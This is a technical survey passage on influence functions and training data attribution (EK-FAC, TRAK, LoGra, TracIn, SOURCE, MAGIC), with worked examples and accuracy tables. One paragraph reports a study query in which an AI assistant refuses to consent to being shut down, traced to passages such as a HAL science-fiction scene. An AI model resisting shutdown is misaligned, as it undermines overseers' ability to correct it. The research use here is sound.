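A layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP weights. On one example, let a be the vector of activations entering the layer and g the gradient with respect to the layer's outputs, before any nonlinearity. The gradient with respect to the weights is the table of products gᵢaⱼ. Its MP entries come from only M + P numbers, and K-FAC uses this structure.

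K-FAC first drops the entries of G that link weights in different layers, which leaves one MP × MP block for each layer.

The exact block is the average of aaᵀ ⊗ ggᵀ, where the Kronecker product ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole second matrix. K-FAC averages the two factors separately and approximates the block as A ⊗ S, where the small matrices A and S are the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. This would be exact if the activations a and gradients g were independent. As with the Fisher matrix, g must be computed using labels drawn from the model's predictions.

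The inverse of A ⊗ S is A⁻¹ ⊗ S⁻¹. To apply it to a vector, one reshapes the vector's entries for this layer into a P × M matrix V and computes S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the exact block has 10¹² entries and takes 4 terabytes. A and S have a million entries each and take 8 megabytes together.

The independence assumption can be badly wrong. Suppose a layer has a single weight and there are two examples. The first has an activation of 1 and an output gradient of 3, and the second has an activation of 3 and an output gradient of 1. The gradient with respect to the weight is the product of the two, which is 3 for both examples, so the average square is 9. K-FAC multiplies the average squared activation, 5, by the average squared output gradient, also 5, and gets 25.

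Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC, or EK-FAC, fixes this part of the error. It finds the eigenvectors of A and S, which form the columns of two matrices, Q_A and Q_S. Together, these eigenvectors define MP directions in the space of the layer's weights. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be an eigenvalue of A times an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC instead makes another pass over the data and measures the average squared gradient along each direction. In the example with one weight, it would give the correct value of 9.

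To do the damped solve, EK-FAC then rotates the table V into the new directions by computing Q_SᵀVQ_A, divides each entry by its measured curvature plus λ, and rotates the result back. Besides the weights, it stores Q_A, Q_S and the MP measured curvatures. Together these contain three times as many numbers as the weights for a square layer, and 5.25 times as many for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs.

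Even with the correction, EK-FAC ignores links between layers, and its eigenvectors are exact only if K-FAC's assumptions hold. Zhu and Cangelosi derive an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on the eigenvalues, and conclude that for large models its error is much smaller than LiSSA's. But their derivation assumes that the eigenvectors are exact, so the bound leaves out the errors that EK-FAC can't correct. Unlike EK-FAC, LiSSA can in principle get as close to the damped answer as one likes by taking more steps.

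### Language models with up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models anyone had applied influence functions to were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on four language models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They included only the weights in the multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that process each token (a word or part of a word) separately. These blocks contain most of the parameters, but the scores exclude any influence that passes through the attention layers.

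A language model's gradient on a passage is a sum over its tokens, and the tokens are not independent. Grosse and colleagues estimated A and S as if the tokens were independent, then used the full summed gradients when measuring the curvatures. In tests on small networks and on the 810-million-parameter model, EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and far faster when there were several queries. The researchers measured accuracy against a modified training objective that keeps the parameters near their trained values, not against full retraining.

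Once the solve required little computation, scanning the training data became the bottleneck. Computing gradients for the whole corpus would have taken as much computation as training the model, potentially for each query. Grosse and colleagues tried two ways around this. One was to first use TF-IDF, a standard text-search score, to select the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the query. This filter was fast, but it missed passages that were related to the query in meaning but worded differently.

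The other approach was to scan unfiltered text, computing each training gradient once and using it for many queries. This requires holding all the solved query vectors in memory, and each is as large as the weights it covers. Storing each layer's table as a product of two thin matrices of rank 32 made this possible for hundreds of queries, with negligible error in the scores. The main experiments scanned at least 10 million passages of 512 tokens, or about 5 billion tokens, a fraction of the corpus.

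One query was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the top 20 passages shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay. On the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages accounted for 12 to 52 percent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. Word order also strongly affected the scores. A passage had almost no influence if the phrases related to the query's completion came before those related to its prompt.

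### More accurate solves

Wang and colleagues combined EK-FAC with an iterative solver in an algorithm called ASTRA. It starts from the EK-FAC answer s, computes the gap between (G + λI)s and v, and applies the EK-FAC inverse to that gap to get a correction. Using the inverse this way is called preconditioning, and it removes most of the difference in curvature between steep and flat directions. Suppose the true curvatures are 0.5 and 0.005 and EK-FAC estimates them as 0.4 and 0.006. The ratios of true to estimated curvature are then 1.25 and 0.83. With exact products and a step size of 1, the error in both directions would fall below 0.1 percent within five steps.

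When the products came from random batches, ASTRA needed a much smaller step size, 0.01 in all four settings where it was reported, and usually converged in fewer than 200 iterations. The improvement was largest for a convolutional image network, where EK-FAC needs extra assumptions. For that network, with scores averaged over several trained models, the rank correlation with retraining rose from 0.25 to 0.6.

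That is good evidence that errors in the solve can limit the quality of the scores, but not every refinement is necessarily worthwhile. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) raises the possibility that influence scores tolerate some errors in the curvature but are very sensitive to others. *Under the Influence* tested influence functions on GPT-2-type language models by checking whether they found training sentences with a known property. The eigenvalue correction gave no clear improvement there, so the researchers used plain K-FAC, which saved a pass over the data. However, they used compressed gradients and judged retrieval, which may be less sensitive to the curvature than the size of a predicted change is.

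For models fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, the DataInf formula takes less computation. It averages the inverses for single examples instead of inverting the average, and the Sherman–Morrison formula gives each of those inverses without any matrix inversion. This approximation is reliable only when the damping λ is large compared with the curvature. For example, with one parameter and two examples whose squared gradients are 1 and 9, the correct inverse at λ = 1 is 0.167 and DataInf gives 0.3. At λ = 100, the two agree to within 0.2 percent.

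### Compressing the gradients

An accurate solve doesn't reduce the computation needed for the scan. Storing the training gradients would avoid recomputing them when there are many queries, but for a model with 8 billion parameters each gradient takes 32 gigabytes. *LoRIF* (2026) identifies this choice between storing and recomputing full gradients as a bottleneck that better curvature approximations don't remove.

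*TRAK* (2023) compresses each gradient with a random matrix and works in five steps:

1. It treats the model's output as linear in the parameters near their trained values. For a classifier, the output is the log-odds of the correct class, so the network becomes a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients.
2. It multiplies each gradient by a random matrix with k columns, which leaves k numbers in place of p.
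3. It scores training example zᵢ by φ(z')ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ(zᵢ)(1 − pᵢ), where φ is a compressed gradient of the output, Φ stacks these for all training examples, and pᵢ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label of zᵢ.
4. It averages over several models, each trained on a random subset of the data, to reduce the effect of chance in training. Saved checkpoints of one model are a cheaper alternative.
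5. It shrinks all the scores towards zero and sets the smallest to exactly zero, on the assumption that only a few training examples matter for each query.

The third step uses the Newton formula for logistic regression without the leverage correction or the weights pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) in the curvature, because they made little difference in *TRAK*'s experiments. Deng and colleagues observe that dropping the leverage correction reduces the formula to an ordinary influence function.

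With k = 4,096, a compressed gradient takes 16 kilobytes, and a million of them take 16 gigabytes. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma justifies compressing at random, because it guarantees that random projection approximately preserves dot products. The typical error in the cosine of the angle between two gradients is about 1/√k, or 0.016 here, so smaller differences between cosines are mostly noise.

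The lemma covers dot products but not the inverse curvature matrix between the gradients. Suppose there are two parameters, with curvatures 1 and 0.01, and we keep only the component of each gradient along the diagonal direction between them. A gradient of length 1 along the first parameter has a self-influence of 1, and one along the second has a self-influence of 100. After projection, both have a self-influence of 0.99. Real methods keep thousands of directions, but they have the same problem because projection mixes low-curvature directions with high-curvature ones, and the compressed curvature matrix can't separate them.

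Deng and colleagues discuss an alternative that avoids this mixing. It uses Arnoldi iteration to find the eigenvectors of H with the largest eigenvalues, and projects onto those. The compressed Hessian is then diagonal, so it is easy to invert. But the projection discards the flat directions, which Wang and colleagues found to be important.

For a model with 8 billion parameters and k of about 4,000, the random matrix would take 128 terabytes to store, and multiplying a gradient by it would take more computation than producing the gradient. Choe and colleagues' method, LoGra, avoids both problems by using the same structure as K-FAC. It compresses the activations a and the output gradients g separately, with two small matrices, and multiplies the results together. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has 16.8 million weights. To reduce its gradient to 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, a full projection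 matrix would need 69 billion entries, while LoGra's two matrices have about half a million in total.

LoGra never forms the full gradient. Its two small matrices can be random, or can keep the leading eigenvectors of A and S. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a dataset of a billion tokens, Choe and colleagues report up to 6,500 times the throughput of EK-FAC with a fifth of the GPU memory. LoGra's matrices take about 1 gigabyte for this model. Because LoGra compresses each layer separately, storage grows with the number of layers. At 4,096 numbers per layer and 100 layers, a million training examples need 1.6 terabytes.

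Another way to reduce both computational demands is to compute the scores on a smaller model. Deng and colleagues describe DsDm, which used a model with 125 million parameters to choose training data for models with up to 1.3 billion. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) argues that data influences models consistently across model sizes. Grosse and colleagues' results suggest a limit to this consistency, since the most influential passages for their smallest and largest models were of quite different kinds. Using a small model as a proxy is easier to justify for selecting data in bulk than for explaining why a much larger model gave a particular answer.

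### Dropping the curvature and normalising the gradients

The simplest choice is to replace H with the identity matrix, which makes the score the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn computes this dot product at several checkpoints during training and adds up the results. A single dot product is a useful baseline because it doesn't require damping or solving a linear system, but it gives too much weight to steep directions. In Grosse and colleagues' tests, it was less accurate than both LiSSA and EK-FAC. On the 810-million-parameter model, the passages it ranked highest had no noticeable connection with the query, while those EK-FAC ranked highest clearly shared words with it.

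Training examples with unusually large gradients can dominate any of these scores, whether or not the score includes the curvature. Suppose the query's gradient is (1, 0), and two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (5, 20). The dot products are 1 and 5, so the second example ranks first, although most of its gradient points in a different direction from the query's. It is likely to rank high for many unrelated queries too. Dividing each gradient by its length turns the scores into cosines, 1 and 0.24, and reverses the order.

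TrackStar's developers scaled it to language models with 8 billion parameters. As Deng and colleagues describe it, the method divides each entry of the gradient by that entry's typical size across examples, applies a random projection, multiplies by the inverse square root of the compressed curvature matrix, and scales the result to length 1. The score is the dot product of two such vectors. *Under the Influence* applied the same scaling to all three methods it compared.

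Normalising the scores discards the size of each example's effect. If the curvature really were the identity, removing the second example would change the query's loss five times as much as removing the first, which is the ratio of their raw scores but can't be recovered from their cosines. Adding up the cosines also no longer estimates the effect of removing a group. Cosines are better suited to finding examples that are specific to a query than to predicting how the query's loss would change without them.

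### Choosing a method

The best method depends on the number of queries and whether there is room to store compressed gradients. For a handful of queries on a small network, an iterative solver avoids the assumptions of K-FAC. For many queries over time on a large model, Deng and colleagues recommend computing and storing a compressed, curvature-corrected gradient for every training example once, so that each new query needs one gradient and a set of dot products. The sizes in the table are rough guides based on where researchers have used each method.

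| Model size and number of queries | Method | Main computation | Storage beyond the model | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10,000 parameters, any number of queries | Exact inverse | About np² + p³ operations, once | p² numbers (0.4 GB for 10,000 parameters) | No inverse, or reversed signs, if H has flat or downward-curving directions |
| Up to millions of parameters, few queries | Conjugate gradients | One product over all the training data per iteration, for each query | A few vectors of length p | Breaks down with downward curvature or noisy batches |
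| Up to hundreds of millions, few queries | LiSSA | Often thousands of small-batch products per query | A few vectors of length p | Diverges if the step is too large; adds hidden damping if it stops early |
| Up to hundreds of millions, few queries, accuracy important | ASTRA | The EK-FAC fit, then a few hundred products per query | As for EK-FAC | Still depends on the damping |
| Up to tens of billions, dozens or hundreds of queries at once | EK-FAC | One fit per model, then one scan of training gradients per batch of queries | At least 3 times the weights covered, plus the compressed queries | Wrong damping; inaccurate for convolutional layers |
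| Models fine-tuned with LoRA | DataInf | Dot products between gradients of the added matrices | One small gradient per example, if stored | Inaccurate when damping is weak |
| Up to hundreds of millions, many queries | TRAK | Gradients and projections for each of several trained models | k numbers per example and model | Too small a k; loss of flat directions |
| Billions, many queries | LoGra | One pass over the training data, then dot products | k numbers per example and layer | Loss of flat directions; large gradients dominate unless normalised |
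| Billions, many queries, ranking only | TrackStar | One pass to fit the curvature and one to store gradients, then dot products | k numbers per example | Scores don't predict the size of an effect |
| Any size, as a baseline | Gradient dot product | One scan of training gradients | None, or k numbers per example if compressed | Steep directions and examples with large gradients dominate |

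## When training has not reached a single minimum

For most networks, training stops before the average gradient reaches zero, and many parameter settings fit the data equally well. With damping and the Gauss–Newton matrix, the influence formula still gives a number, but that number may not match the effect of removing an example.

Suppose gradient descent fits the three-point model y = θx to (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1, and stops after two steps. The slope rises to 0.767 and then to 1.176, still below the minimum at 1.643. If we remove the third point but still divide the summed gradients by three, the slope after two steps is 0.306. Removing the point therefore changes the slope by −0.870. The influence formula, evaluated at 1.176, predicts a change of −0.530. Dividing by 1 − h, which made the estimate exact at the minimum, now gives −1.484,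 which is much too large a change.

It is also unclear how to define the true effect of removing the third point. If training continued from 1.176 without that point, the slope would settle at 1.000, a change of only −0.176. But further training on all three points would have raised the slope to 1.643, so this change combines the effect of removing the point with the effect of training longer.

### Many solutions that fit equally well

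*Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2025) uses the model y = w₁w₂x with the training points (1, 2) and (2, 4). Every pair of weights with w₁w₂ = 2 fits both points perfectly. If training ends at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2, the Hessian has rows (10, 5) and (5, 2.5). It has no inverse because the loss has zero curvature in the direction (1, −2).

Their remedy is to treat the outcome of training as a set of solutions. When the training inputs change by Δx, they collect every shift v in the weights that satisfies

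Hv + MΔx = 0,

where M is the mixed derivative of the average loss with respect to the weights and the training inputs. This collection, known as the graphical derivative, takes the place of the single answer −H⁻¹MΔx. If H has an inverse, the collection contains only that answer, and the method reduces to the ordinary influence formula for edited examples.

In the example, both inputs shrink by a fifth, to 0.8 and 1.6, and the labels stay the same. The equation becomes 2v₁ + v₂ = 0.4, so the estimated solutions form a straight line through the space of weights. The exact solutions form the curve w₁w₂ = 2.5. The point on the line nearest the old weights is (1.16, 2.08), which is 0.18 away, and the nearest point on the curve is 0.22 away. A slightly damped inverse would give almost exactly the nearest point on the line and would not reveal that there are other solutions.

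For this model, the choice of solution doesn't affect predictions. In a larger network, two solutions can give the same predictions on all the training data but different predictions on a query. If the query's gradient has a component in a flat direction, the equation doesn't determine the effect on that query.

Wang, Wang and Ban also prove a stability result for fully connected ReLU networks trained with squared error. Near the trained weights, the distance from the solutions for the changed data to the original solutions is at most a constant times the size of the change. The proof assumes that the matrix formed by placing H and M side by side has full rank. A single-output network with more weights than training examples can't meet this condition if it fits every example exactly, because every column of both matrices is then a linear combination of the output gradients, and there is only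 one gradient per example. The two-weight model doesn't meet it either. Wang, Wang and Ban say the estimates can still be reasonably accurate when the assumptions fail, and they applied the method to ResNet-56, an image network, but the guarantee doesn't cover these cases.

### The question that the damped formula answers

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, asked what the damped formula does estimate. Their answer is the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. If training stopped at the parameters θˢ, the PBRF gives for each ε the parameters θ that minimise

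(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f, fˢ) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here f is the model's output for training example i at θ, and fˢ is its output at θˢ. The Bregman divergence Dᵢ is the amount by which the loss at f exceeds a straight-line extrapolation from fˢ:

Dᵢ(f, fˢ) = Lᵢ(f) − Lᵢ(fˢ) − ∇Lᵢ(fˢ)ᵀ(f − fˢ).

For squared error this is ½(f − fˢ)², so the model's own earlier prediction replaces the label. Setting ε = −1/n corresponds to removing z. The PBRF therefore describes how the parameters would change if one raised the loss on z while keeping the predictions on the training data, and the parameters themselves, close to their current values.

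At ε = 0 the best choice is θˢ, even if training stopped early, because the divergences and the penalty are both zero there. The curvature at that point is G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix. Differentiating the zero-gradient condition as before gives

dθ/dε = −(G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This is the damped influence formula, and its derivation doesn't require convergence or a unique minimum. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the formula as the exact influence for a different object, rather than an approximation. The construction does require a loss that is convex in the model's outputs, as cross-entropy is (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

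In the three-point model without damping, if training has converged, the PBRF and retraining both give a slope of 1.000 when the third point is removed. After only two steps of training, the PBRF gives −0.308, while rerunning those two steps without the point gives 0.306.

Bae, Ng and colleagues divide the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- **Warm-start gap:** retraining from the original random start can reach a different solution from continuing at the trained parameters.
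- **Proximity gap:** damping keeps the parameters closer to their trained values than retraining would.
- **Non-convergence gap:** continued training moves the parameters even if no example is removed.
- **Linearisation error:** the formula follows a straight line where the PBRF curves.
- **Solver error:** LiSSA or another solver doesn't find the exact answer.

For a range of models, they measured each part by leaving out 20 random training examples, one at a time. All five parts were small for logistic regression. For neural networks, the three gaps were larger than the two errors, and in a small language model the non-convergence gap was the largest. The table gives the correlations between the estimated and measured changes in test loss for networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits.

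| Network | Retraining from the original start | Continuing from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

Twenty deletions are too few to compare the networks with each other, but the last column clearly differs from the others. The rank correlations with the PBRF were lower for some networks, such as LeNet (0.52), so a few large effects probably account for part of the agreement.

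Bae, Ng and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately approximate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining, and propose the PBRF as the standard for judging them. Grosse and colleagues used this standard when they tested EK-FAC on language models. There is a good argument for it, since someone studying the effect of an example usually doesn't care what further training would do. But the PBRF is constructed so that the influence function formula is its derivative. Agreement with it shows that the solver works and that the linear approximation is good, but is little evidence of what would happen if someone removed the example and trained again. More damping reduces the solver and linearization errors but widens the proximity gap, so the match with the PBRF can improve while the match with retraining gets worse.

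### Differentiating through the training run

The alternative, called unrolling, is to differentiate the training procedure itself. Giving z extra weight ε changes each step that uses it by −ηεg, where η is the learning rate and g is the gradient on z at that step. Each later step multiplies the accumulated shift in the parameters by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian at that step, so the shift decays quickly in directions of high curvature and persists in flat ones.

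In the two-step run, the gradients on the third point are −18 and −11.1. The first step contributes 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, which the second step shrinks to 0.96. The second step adds 1.11, so the derivative is 2.07. Multiplying by ε = −1/3 gives −0.690, which is closer to the true −0.870 than the influence formula's −0.530. The remaining error comes from using a derivative for a large change.

Unrolling doesn't need a zero gradient or an invertible Hessian, and it accounts for the learning-rate schedule and when each example appeared. But a direct implementation stores the parameters at every step. As of 2024, the largest network known to have been analyzed with exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters.

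### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from the loss on the query z', which changes at every training step. In its ideal form, TracIn scores a training example by the total fall in this loss over the steps that used the example. If each step uses one example, the scores of all the examples add up to the whole fall in the query's loss during training. Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that training one example at a time with plain gradient descent is unrealistic. The practical version, TracInCP, instead uses k saved checkpoints θ₁, …, θₖ:

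score = Σ ηᵢ ∇L(z', θᵢ) · ∇L(z, θᵢ).

It stores the k checkpoints and computes k gradients for each training example and each query. The formula assumes that training uses each example once between checkpoints, with a constant learning rate.

For a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters, the gradient product accurately predicted the change in loss over a single step, with a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes. The choice of checkpoints has a larger effect on accuracy. Checkpoints from periods when the loss was falling fast reproduced the full scores better than the same number of evenly spaced ones. One checkpoint from the middle of training did better than the last one, because gradients are small late in training.

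TracIn leaves out the factors I − ηH, so it doesn't account for how later steps change an example's contribution. In the two-step run, the third point gets a TracIn score of 11.0 for the query (4, 4) because it helped move the slope from 0 towards 1, the correct value for that query. But the final slope is 1.176, and a little more weight on the third point would push it further above 1 and raise the query's loss, so the point is harmful by the definition used in this reference.

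When a dataset contains two identical examples, deleting one may change almost nothing, so the leave-one-out effect is small for both, even if the pair matters a great deal. TracIn gives credit to each copy, which Pruthi and colleagues see as an advantage. TracIn is therefore suitable for finding which examples contributed to learning something, but it is a poor predictor of the effect of deleting one of them.

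### SOURCE

Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, keep the factors that TracIn drops and avoid storing every step. Their method, SOURCE, divides the run into segments and treats the curvature H and the gradient g on z as constant within each one. If a segment has K steps with learning rate η, removing z shifts the parameters at the end of that segment by

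r = (1/n)(I − e^(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g.

Each later segment multiplies this shift by its own factor S = e^(−ηKH). The full calculation has four steps:

1. Save C checkpoints during training and group them into L segments. The paper's main experiments use six checkpoints and three segments.
2. In each segment, average the gradient on z and the EK-FAC curvature over the checkpoints.
3. Compute r for each segment and multiply it by S for every later segment.
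4. Add up the results and take the dot product with the query's gradient at the end of training.

SOURCE stores C checkpoints and takes C times as much computation as an ordinary influence estimate with EK-FAC. A variant that averages the parameters within each segment takes L times as much. With a single segment, the formula gives −0.631 for the two-step run, close to the exact derivative of −0.690.

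The expression for r also shows that damping roughly imitates a training run of limited length. In a direction with curvature σ, SOURCE replaces 1/σ with (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ. Suppose ηK is 10. For a curvature of 1, the factor is 1.00, the same as the plain inverse. For a curvature of 0.01, it is 9.5, where the plain inverse gives 100, because the run is too short for the parameters to move far in such a flat direction. A damped inverse, 1/(σ + λ), with λ = 1/(ηK) = 0.1 gives similar values of 0.91 and 9.1. The learning rate η and number of steps K therefore suggest a value for λ, which analysts otherwise have to tune by hand.

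SOURCE can also separate stages of training. If a model is trained on one dataset and then on another, the effect of an example from the first dataset is S₂r₁, where r₁ is the shift the example causes during the first stage and S₂ is the factor for the second stage. An ordinary influence function has to pool the two datasets and assume that the final parameters are optimal for both, which is false if the model has forgotten part of the first.

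Bae, Lin and colleagues tested SOURCE on networks with between 560,000 and 120 million parameters. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and measured outputs when models are retrained on random subsets of the data. Using a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions on every task. When the researchers averaged each method over ten runs, another method scored higher only on CIFAR-10. SOURCE's advantage was clearest for networks trained for just three epochs (passes over the data) and for networks trained on two datasets in turn. Influence functions did worse than TracIn in the three-epoch runs, although they had done better than TracIn on networks trained close to convergence.

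### MAGIC

SOURCE estimates an average over possible training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead ask how one specific model would have differed. They fix the random initialisation and the order of the data, so that the final parameters depend only on the weights of the training examples. Their method then computes the exact derivative of the query's loss with respect to all of those weights, by working backwards through training:

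1. Compute the gradient of the query's loss with respect to the final state of the optimiser, which includes the parameters.
2. Reload the previous state and its batch of data.
3. Compute how the weight of each example in the batch affects the query's loss through this step, and add the result to that example's score.
4. Convert the gradient into one with respect to the earlier state, and repeat from the second step until the start of training.

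For the slope in the two-step run, the backward pass gives 1.11 for the last step and 0.533 × 1.8 = 0.96 for the step before it. The total is again 2.07, but a single backward pass computes the scores of all the training examples at once.

The algorithm saves a few states and recomputes the rest. For a run of T steps, it needs the equivalent of about T + T log T training steps, and memory for about log T states. In practice, each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on one GPU, while TRAK and EK-FAC took 20 to 100 times as long. However, MAGIC's computation grows in proportion to the number of queries, while theirs stays roughly constant.

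When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1 percent of the training data, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For a two-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned with LoRA, MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, where TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by orders of magnitude. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the test used one fixed training run and most earlier methods aim to predict an average over runs. MAGIC's predictions became less accurate when the researchers removed as much as 20 percent of the data, as first-order estimates usually do when the change is large.

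MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that doubling a small change in an example's weight should roughly double the effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and making them smooth can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it is often enough to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the resulting model as the starting point. The scores then exclude any effect of the data used in those early steps.

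### The Memory-Perturbation Equation

In *The Memory Perturbation Equation*, Nickl, Xu and colleagues (2023) showed how to compute sensitivities during training without differentiating through earlier steps. They represent the state of training as a probability distribution over the parameters. Under Bayes' rule, each training example multiplies this distribution by a likelihood, so removing the example means dividing by that likelihood. For Gaussians and related distributions, this means subtracting the likelihood's natural parameters (the numbers that specify it) from the distribution's.

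In the three-point model, the sums Σxy = 23 and Σx² = 14 determine the distribution. Their ratio is the fitted slope, 1.643. The third point contributes 18 to the first sum and 9 to the second. Subtracting these contributions leaves 5 in each sum, so the slope without the third point is exactly 1. This needs no leverage correction, because the subtraction removes the point's contribution to the curvature, Σx², as well as to Σxy.

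Neural networks don't follow Bayes' rule exactly, but earlier work had shown that gradient descent, Newton's method and the optimiser Adam are approximations to a Bayesian update. The contribution of example j then comes from its natural gradient g̃ⱼ, which is the gradient of its expected loss with respect to the natural parameters, multiplied by the inverse Fisher matrix. If ψ stands for the natural parameters at some step, removing a group of examples gives

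ψ(without the group) − ψ ≈ ρ Σ g̃ⱼ(ψ),

where the sum runs over the group and ρ is a learning rate, often set to 1. This is the Memory-Perturbation Equation. It applies at any step of training, and it can handle losses that have no derivative. For linear regression it gives the exact effect of deletion. With a Gaussian centred on the minimum and a further approximation, it gives the ordinary influence function.

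For Gaussian distributions, the sensitivity to an example depends on the product of the model's prediction error and its uncertainty about that prediction. The third point has an error of 1.071, and the variance of the prediction without that point is 9/5. Their product, 1.93, equals the drop in the prediction at x = 3 when the point is removed. An example with a large error therefore has little effect if the rest of the data already determines the prediction there.

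Nickl and colleagues also used the equation to predict generalisation. While training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, they estimated what the loss on each training example would have been if that example had been left out. This leave-one-out score, calculated from training data alone, showed trends similar to those of the test loss. It could therefore help to decide when to stop training if no data can be spared for validation. The similarity is weaker evidence that the estimates for individual examples are accurate, because their errors can cancel when the estimates are combined.

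### Tests of trajectory methods in 2026

In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured where the errors of unrolling come from. They removed one example from one training step, replayed the remaining steps, and compared the change in validation loss with unrolling's estimate. They distinguished errors caused by a formula that doesn't match the training procedure, errors caused by the first-order approximation, and errors caused by rounding and other hardware effects, which were small.

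The main mismatch was in the optimiser, because many unrolling formulas assume plain gradient descent but developers usually train modern networks with AdamW. AdamW keeps running averages of the gradients and of their squares, and uses both to scale each step, so removing an example also changes how later steps are scaled. The researchers derived a version called AdamW-influence that tracks the parameters and both averages. It needs about three times as much working memory and computation as the version for plain gradient descent. The table shows the rank correlation of each version with the measured effects, at the highest and lowest learning rates reported for each model.

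| Model | Learning rate | Plain gradient descent formula | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small perceptron, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Alpaca | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The corrected formula did better in every row, but at high learning rates it was still inaccurate for three of the four models. A larger step moves the parameters further from the point where the linear approximation is exact, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. For examples used near the end of training, the correlation within a step was almost perfect at all three learning rates tested on MNIST. The results for the two language models had another source of error, because the researchers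 saved memory by tracking only 512 parameters at a time for GPT-2 and 256 for Llama, then averaging the results over ten random selections.

They also derived an error estimate that requires one more Hessian-vector product per step but no retraining. Its rank correlation with the true errors was between 0.83 and 0.89 in four tests on MNIST. The estimate could help identify the examples whose scores are least reliable.

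In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested MAGIC on language models learning a new skill. They trained models with 86 million and 152 million parameters from scratch, on equal amounts of web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic came in four forms: worked examples, single facts, verbal procedures and lines of code. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, and they tested the models on 200 problems that add and then multiply. The larger model eventually solved all 200.

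MAGIC failed over the full training run of the smaller model. The gradient grew by 0.4 to 0.5 percent per step as it was carried backwards. Over 30,518 steps, that compounds to a factor of more than 10⁵⁰, which is beyond the range of single-precision numbers, and 44.7 percent of the scores were infinite or undefined. Limiting the size of the gradient kept the scores finite, but their LDS was only 0.22 and 0.17 in two runs. With 12 retrained models per run, neither figure is distinguishable from chance.

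Short windows of training worked much better. The researchers started from a checkpoint of the larger model, trained for 100 more steps, and scored only the data used in those steps. They then removed a random 1 percent of that data and retrained from the same checkpoint, repeating this 48 times for each window.

| Problems solved at the start of the window | Median LDS |
|---|---|
| 0 of 200 | 0.991 |
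| 17 of 200 | 0.863 |
| 89 of 200 | 0.992 |
| 174 of 200 | 0.991 |

The prediction was weakest just as the skill was appearing. On a subset of the windows across both model sizes, a gradient dot product at the starting checkpoint scored between −0.08 and 0.21, so following even 100 steps of training made a large difference.

The validity of the scores also depended on the training recipe. On the smaller model, with batches of 256 passages, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for windows of 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. With 64 passages per batch it was 0.08, and with 512 it was 0.97 to 0.99. But smaller batches also meant more steps, so these tests can't separate the effect of batch size from that of the number of steps. The smoothing constant in AdamW mattered too. At zero, the scores were not finite, and at 10⁻⁶, the LDS was 0.96. At 10⁻⁴ or more, the model never learned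 the arithmetic, so a setting that makes attribution easier can prevent the behaviour under study.

The rankings of individual passages didn't carry over to runs with a different random seed, batch size or optimiser (correlations were below 0.1), but patterns among the four kinds of arithmetic did. Worked examples and single facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages. When Lee and colleagues removed all the worked examples from a longer stretch of training, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with an average of 148 when they removed the same amount of random data. It solved 126 when they removed the single facts. Part of the effect of the worked examples may come from their format, which matched the test's.

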